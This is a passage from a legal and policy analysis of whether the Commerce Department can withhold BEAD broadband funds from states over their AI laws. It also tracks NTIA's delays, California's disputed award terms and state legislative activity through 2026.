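The rest of the statute gives the administration little help. Congress fixed each state's share by formula, and McGrail argues that NTIA cannot use its general power of approval to override that formula. NTIA can answer that the U.S. Code makes every allocation subject to approval and that Congress expected some refusals. But if NTIA refuses a state's proposal, cities and counties may apply in the state's place, which would weaken a penalty aimed at the state legislature. And once NTIA approves a final proposal, it "shall make available" the rest of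 the state's allocation. NTIA has now approved all 56 final proposals. To withhold the money for non-deployment spending, it would have to argue that those approvals did not cover such spending, because it had withdrawn that part of the plans in June 2025.

NTIA can also take back grants, but the order does not cite this power. The BEAD statute allows it for misconduct in distributing the money, poor performance, or wasteful or fraudulent spending. Having an AI law is not one of these grounds, although the statute also preserves any powers NTIA has under other laws.

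### The Supreme Court's rules

Even if the statute were ambiguous, the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine would favor the states. It requires clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides matters of vast economic and political significance. Using $21 billion to settle who regulates AI would plausibly qualify, and the BEAD statute never mentions AI. The administration could reply that the Court developed the doctrine for regulations, whereas states are free to refuse a grant condition. *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023) weakens that reply, because the Court applied the doctrine to student loan cancellation and declined to exempt benefit programs.

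The Constitution also limits funding conditions. The leading case, *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), upheld a drinking-age condition on federal highway money. The Court held that a condition must serve the general welfare, be clear, relate to the purpose of the program, not require anything unconstitutional and not amount to compulsion. The arguments over the order mostly concern clarity, relatedness and compulsion.

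The states' strongest argument is that Congress must state a condition plainly enough for a state to know what it is accepting. The Court has also warned against surprising states with new terms after they have joined a program, and states joined BEAD years before the order. NTIA can argue that states would see the policy notice before accepting the remaining money. McGrail answers that a state must be able to find the condition in the statute, or in rules that the statute clearly authorizes, so NTIA's argument largely depends on whether it has the power to impose the condition.

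Whether the condition is sufficiently related to the broadband program is a closer question. In *Dole*, the Court accepted that a drinking age of 21 made highways safer. The order links AI laws to broadband on the grounds that AI creates demand for fast connections. That may be true in general, but it hardly explains how Colorado's notices to job applicants would hurt a rural network. Bullock finds the argument hard to take seriously. A judge might still accept it, since *Dole* did not demand a very close connection.

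The argument that the order coerces states is weaker, though Bullock considers it arguable. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to withhold all of a state's Medicaid funding, which was more than 10 percent of a state's budget, to make it expand the program. McGrail calculates that even the most exposed states would lose only 2 or 3 percent of a year's spending under the order, and only once. West Virginia's non-deployment funds equal about 2.8 percent of its $20.4 billion budget, and Colorado's would equal around 1 percent.

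### Whether a court would decide

Commerce's best defense may be that courts have little power to review NTIA's decisions. The BEAD statute exempts those decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that normally lets people challenge an agency's decision as unreasonable or unauthorized. States must sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and that court must uphold the decision unless it finds corruption, fraud, bias or similar misconduct, a list that does not include legal error.

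In 2025 the Department of Transportation tried to make its grant recipients help enforce immigration law, and a federal court in Rhode Island ruled against it in November. The court found that the department had exceeded its statutory authority, acted arbitrarily and violated the Constitution's limits on spending conditions. In a similar case against Commerce, the BEAD exemption would probably rule out the claim that the department acted arbitrarily, and the special standard of review could block the claim that it exceeded its statutory authority.

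States could try to get around these obstacles by arguing that a decision outside NTIA's authority was not made "under" the BEAD statute, although the Supreme Court called this route very narrow in *NRC v. Texas* (2025). Constitutional claims have a better chance because courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to bar such claims. States might also challenge Commerce's list, since the exemption covers only decisions that the Assistant Secretary makes under the BEAD statute, and the Secretary is to publish the list under section 902(b). Commerce would reply that a list has no legal effect, but this would be harder to maintain once funding depended on the list.

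The exemption also does not cover the Congressional Review Act, as GAO's opinion on the June 2025 notice shows. NTIA would probably have to submit an AI policy notice to Congress before it could take effect, and Congress could vote to overturn it.

The states have the better argument about what the BEAD statute allows, but they could still lose because of limits on judicial review. Even if they win, it could take years, and Bullock thinks the delay might deter some legislatures.

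### What Congress's refusal proves

Opponents of the order also point to the Senate's 99–1 vote against the moratorium. They argue that Cruz would have had little need to amend the BEAD statute if it already allowed Commerce to withhold money over AI laws. But courts generally treat a failed bill as weak evidence of what an earlier law means, because legislators reject bills for many reasons. The moratorium also differed from the order in that it would have suspended most state AI regulation in participating states, while the order penalizes only laws that Commerce lists. But the order puts existing money at risk in every state, not only in those that accept new funds.

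The vote better supports the major questions argument. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court treated Congress's repeated refusal to adopt a similar program as a reason to doubt the EPA's claim that it had the power to create one.

### "To the maximum extent allowed by Federal law"

This phrase requires NTIA to withhold as much as it legally can, which may be less than the whole remainder, or nothing. The order cannot add to NTIA's powers, and section 9 repeats that officials must carry it out "consistent with applicable law". If NTIA's lawyers concluded that the BEAD statute does not let the agency consider AI laws, a policy notice that did not withhold any money over those laws could still comply with section 5(a).

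The phrase also protects the order from an early lawsuit. A state that sued before NTIA issued its notice would struggle to show that it would lose any money, because the amount depends on a legal judgment the agency has not yet announced. Meanwhile, legislators considering an AI bill have to guess what that judgment will be.

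## What Commerce has done since the order

By early December 2026, Commerce had not published the evaluation of state AI laws or the policy notice on BEAD money, both of which Trump's order required by March 11. Meanwhile, NTIA withheld the non-deployment funds from every state, reserved part of the remainder for more construction, and used BEAD awards against state laws on broadband service.

### Two missing documents

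A few days before the March 11 deadline, NTIA said it was "taking additional time" to review public comments on uses for the leftover money. It did not issue the policy notice by the deadline. *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (Axios, April 24) reported that the evaluation was also overdue and that Commerce had not answered Axios' questions. A White House official told Axios to expect more progress in the coming weeks and months. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) noted that both documents were still missing on June 22. Jung, a lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, favors preemption by Congress and had no obvious reason to understate Commerce's progress.

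Roth testified before a House subcommittee eight days later. According to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026), she said broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship", which is close to the theory behind the order, but that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the policy notice. She promised only that the result would comply with the law, so the notice might not withhold any money. Doris Matsui, a California Democrat who has cosponsored a bill to repeal the order, told Roth that Congress had never made broadband money depend on a state's AI policy.

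Roll Call reported on September 29 that NTIA had still not released the policy notice, and there was no sign of the notice or the evaluation by early December. The last article to say outright that the evaluation had not been published dates from June, but publication would have started the FCC's 90-day clock and would almost certainly have been noticed. Some websites wrongly report that Commerce published the evaluation on March 11, apparently because they mistook the deadline for the publication date. The lists of laws they attribute to Commerce are therefore unreliable.

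The legal weaknesses of the funding condition may explain some of the delay, because states could challenge a published notice in court. Jung offers another explanation, that the administration has shifted its effort to Congress.

### Laws proposed for the list

Two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, did propose laws for the evaluation. In a letter to Lutnick on February 19, Evans (2026) and Langworthy named three from their own states:

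- **Colorado's 2024 AI law.** They called its requirements vague, duplicative and technically infeasible, and cited a think tank's estimate that it could cost the state 40,000 jobs by 2030.
- **New York's RAISE Act**, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. It regulates developers of frontier models. They objected to its audits, incident reports and liability rules, and to its reach over companies outside New York.
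- **New York City's Local Law 144**, which makes employers that use AI in hiring check their tools for disparate impact on different groups.

Only the RAISE Act is still a strong candidate. Colorado replaced its law in May. Local Law 144 is a city ordinance, and the order tells Commerce to evaluate state laws. The complaint about the RAISE Act also seems partly out of date. Evans and Langworthy wrote that it requires annual audits, but later accounts say Illinois added independent audits when it built on the California and New York laws.

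The letter is a poor guide to what Commerce would publish. Evans and Langworthy said their list was incomplete, and they left out California, whose frontier-model law the White House had attacked by name in the leaked draft of the order.

### The leftover money

Early in 2026 NTIA held listening sessions on how states might use their non-deployment funds. Speakers concentrated on helping people get online through cheaper service, devices and training. NTIA highlighted other ideas, including better 911 emergency systems, faster permits and the problem of screen time in classrooms. Commerce then repeatedly postponed its decision:

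| Date in 2026 | What Commerce or NTIA said | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early March | NTIA needed more time to review comments | No guidance and no AI policy notice by March 11 |
| April | Lutnick expected a plan "over the next two months" | No plan by the end of June |
| June 30 | Roth promised guidance "this summer" | A notice on September 3 that covered only construction |
| September 4 | NTIA would address other uses once it knew more about the cost of the new construction round | No guidance reported by early December |

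An NTIA spokesperson told Broadband Breakfast that the September notice was the guidance Roth had promised. That is a generous reading of her testimony, because lawmakers had been asking about the non-deployment funds, and the notice left the uses of those funds to be addressed later.

The new construction round apparently has no AI condition. Broadband Breakfast described the round's rules in detail without mentioning one, and wrote that the later guidance would have to specify which states lose money over "onerous" AI laws. A state can therefore spend part of its remaining money on construction even if Commerce later lists one of its AI laws as onerous.

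A cost cap will partly determine how much of the remaining money the round uses. NTIA will base each state's limit on the number of newly eligible locations and the average funding per location in the state's approved plan, according to Broadband Breakfast. Nationally, the approved plans cost about $4,800 per location. At that price, the 477,000 locations in NTIA's tentative count would cost about $2.3 billion, less than half of Santorelli's lowest estimate, leaving roughly $19 billion of the $21 billion that NTIA expected to remain. The cost could be higher because NTIA may waive the cap in extraordinary circumstances. States also want to use the money for other purposes. Minnesota, for example, has asked to use some of it to help providers whose equipment costs have risen.

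The round could last until about August 2027. The lists of locations reached states in early November, and states and NTIA have up to 97 days to settle them. States then get 90 days for bidding, and NTIA gets another 90 to approve the results. But NTIA will have a good idea of the maximum cost once it sets the caps, possibly in early 2027, and would not need to wait for the end of the round to issue its other guidance.

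Some Republican senators have pressed for the money. In March, Deb Fischer of Nebraska, Jerry Moran of Kansas and Susan Collins of Maine asked for another construction round, according to Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026). Fischer also wants states to be able to spend the money on precision agriculture. In September, Collins and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, joined four senators from the Democratic caucus in a letter to NTIA. They called the new round "a worthy goal" but said NTIA could release the non-deployment funds at the same time.

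The delay weakens the incentive the order was meant to create. No state can spend its non-deployment funds yet, whether it has no AI laws or many. A legislature that repealed an AI law now would not get the money any sooner.

### California's award

NTIA has been much more forceful about state broadband laws. Condition 50, the award term that shields BEAD providers from state price and net neutrality rules, also covers the providers' affiliates. Under NTIA's *General Terms and Conditions* (2025), a state must write this protection into its contract with every provider. NTIA told providers in *BEAD Subgrantees Protect Your Rights* (2026) that this gives them "an enforceable contractual right". A provider could thus try to block enforcement of those state rules without waiting for NTIA to act.

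NTIA issued California's $1.42 billion award on August 31 to connect about 270,000 homes and businesses. Stanford law professor van Schewick (2026) calculated in *California Is Being Asked to Give Up 14 Years of Broadband Protections* that about 69 percent of the money was to go to Comcast, AT&T, Verizon, Amazon and SpaceX. Condition 50 would therefore protect most of the state's large internet providers. Van Schewick gave the example of a $20-a-month plan for poor households that California had required Verizon to offer when the state approved the company's purchase of Frontier. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group that opposes the condition, put the cost to Californians at up to $16 billion through 2040, according to Johnson (2026) in *California accepts big broadband money from Trump*.

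The California Public Utilities Commission accepted the award on November 2 but disputed the terms. The state still wanted to enforce its net neutrality law and its "carrier of last resort" rules, according to Neenan's *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions* (2026). Carrier-of-last-resort rules require a telephone company to offer basic service to everyone in its territory. In its letter, the commission said it could not waive duties that state law imposes on it or bind other California authorities. It would sign contracts with providers only if the disagreements were resolved and other conditions were met, according to The Dispute Index's *California's BEAD award and the net neutrality condition* (2026).

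NTIA replied that the award terms were "the entire agreement". California probably could not change them with a letter. Even van Schewick, who had urged the state to sue before accepting, said that the letter preserved California's legal arguments but left the terms as they were. A court may still find Condition 50 unlawful.

California was the last state to accept BEAD money, so NTIA has now attached the condition to awards nationwide. This shows that the agency will use grants against state law and that states will sign rather than lose their construction money. It is less clear whether they will stop enforcing their laws. New York caps broadband prices for low-income households, and according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA to BEAD Winners*, its broadband office said in the spring that providers must obey "all applicable laws", including the cap.

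A state would find it harder to use California's approach against the AI condition. Condition 50 requires a promise in return for money, and a state can take the money while disputing the promise. Section 5(a) of the order would instead make a state ineligible from the start, so it would have no award to accept under protest unless NTIA offered one in exchange for a promise not to enforce its AI law.

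NTIA issued the general award terms on November 18, 2025, about three weeks before the order, and they do not mention AI. Condition 50 covers only rules on "broadband internet service", which would not include a law on chatbots or hiring software. Individual awards can carry additional conditions, but the reports on California's dispute describe none about AI.

Under one general term, Commerce can end an award that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities", to the extent the law permits. NTIA relied on the regulation behind this term when it withdrew its approval of three states' plans in June 2025. It might try to use the term against a state with an AI law, but the order does not mention this option, and the legal objections to the funding condition would apply here too.

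California also stands to lose a smaller share of its allocation from the AI condition than most states. Its full BEAD allocation is about $1.8 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California BEAD Plan Delayed Again* (2025). The award uses $1.42 billion of that, leaving about $400 million, a little over a fifth, compared with about half nationally. The new construction round will reduce that remainder further.

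### State legislatures since the order

States have continued to pass AI laws, though fewer states had done so by mid-2026 than a year earlier. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Tech Policy Press), Brennen (2026) counted 109 new AI laws in 29 states by July 1. By the same date in 2025, 39 states had passed 121.

Other accounts describe continued expansion because they count bills. A policy analyst in ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), an Associated Press story from June, said that more AI bills were introduced in 2026 than in 2025. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, reported on December 1 that nearly every state with a legislative session that year had considered AI legislation. Most bills fail, so the number of bills can rise while the number of laws falls. CCIA also wants uniform national rules, which gives it a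 reason to emphasize state activity. Counts of enacted laws differ too. Brennen gives 159 AI laws for all of 2025, while Evans and Langworthy cited 145.

Legislative calendars account for some of the drop from 39 states to 29, which might otherwise suggest that the order deterred legislatures. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold no regular session in even-numbered years, and some others, such as Oregon and Washington, hold shorter ones. Ten of the 21 states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1, including California, which later enacted several.

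Brennen also compared the states' BEAD allocations. If the funding threat worked, states with more money at stake should have been less likely to legislate. In July, states without a new AI law had an average allocation of $920.9 million and those with one had $742.2 million, but two large states account for the difference. Moving California into the group with new laws changes the averages to about $874 million and $780 million, respectively. (Brennen gives these two figures but assigns them to the wrong groups.) Leaving out Texas as well, which has the largest allocation and had no regular session, lowers the average for states without a new law to about $745 million, less than for the states that legislated. This supports Brennen's conclusion that there was no clear pattern related to BEAD, but the test is crude because it uses each state's whole allocation and not just the part the order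 puts at risk.

Federal pressure may have had more effect on the content of state laws. In 2026 states turned toward child safety, consumer protection and data centers. They enacted 14 laws on companion chatbots, eight in states under full Republican control and six under full Democratic control, while broad laws against algorithmic discrimination nearly disappeared. Brennen suggests that legislators may have felt safer legislating on subjects that Trump had exempted from his proposal to Congress, but adds that child safety and data centers would probably have drawn attention anyway.

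None of these figures isolates the effect of the funding threat. Legislators also had to consider possible lawsuits and federal preemption bills, and Axios reported that the White House was contacting lawmakers in Republican states to seek changes to AI bills it disliked. Governors had vetoed or resisted some of the broadest proposals before the order. Statements from legislators that they dropped a bill because of BEAD would be better evidence than any of these counts.

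Illinois, for one, was not deterred. Its legislature passed a frontier-model bill almost unanimously while the state was still waiting for NTIA to approve its BEAD plan. "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent," the bill's sponsor, Senator Mary Edly-Allen, told the Associated Press. The bill was law by October, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

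### Action without Commerce's list

The FCC is still waiting for the evaluation, but other agencies have gone ahead without it. The Federal Trade Commission also missed its March deadline but proposed its policy statement in July. FTC (2026) argued that Colorado's AI law seemed to force companies to alter their models' outputs and that federal law preempts such a statute where the two conflict. Sequeira (2026) pointed out in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that Colorado had already repealed the law by then. A policy statement explains how an agency interprets the law and cannot by itself displace a state statute.

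The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9 and joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado in April. Colorado's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement the same day, and the court blocked it three days later. Jung calls this the Task Force's first win, although a private company had brought the case and the state had offered little resistance. He expects the department to have more difficulty with suits it files alone, and each suit can challenge only one law.

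In March the White House sent Congress a four-page framework for preempting state AI laws. Jung describes three bills or drafts from 2026 and does not say that any of them would use broadband money. Blackburn's draft would preempt state laws that conflict with its own rules. The Great American AI Act is a draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would block states for three years from enforcing laws on developing AI models, as GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) also reports, but states could still regulate how people and businesses use AI. The draft quickly met opposition from House Democrats.

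The third bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, would give Commerce a larger role. Sponsored by Cantwell and Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, it would write Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation into law and have the center help other agencies develop voluntary best practices for AI. Jung argues that this would let federal agencies take over the whole field of AI regulation and so preempt state laws by implication. That seems doubtful, because a company can usually follow both a voluntary federal practice and a binding state law.
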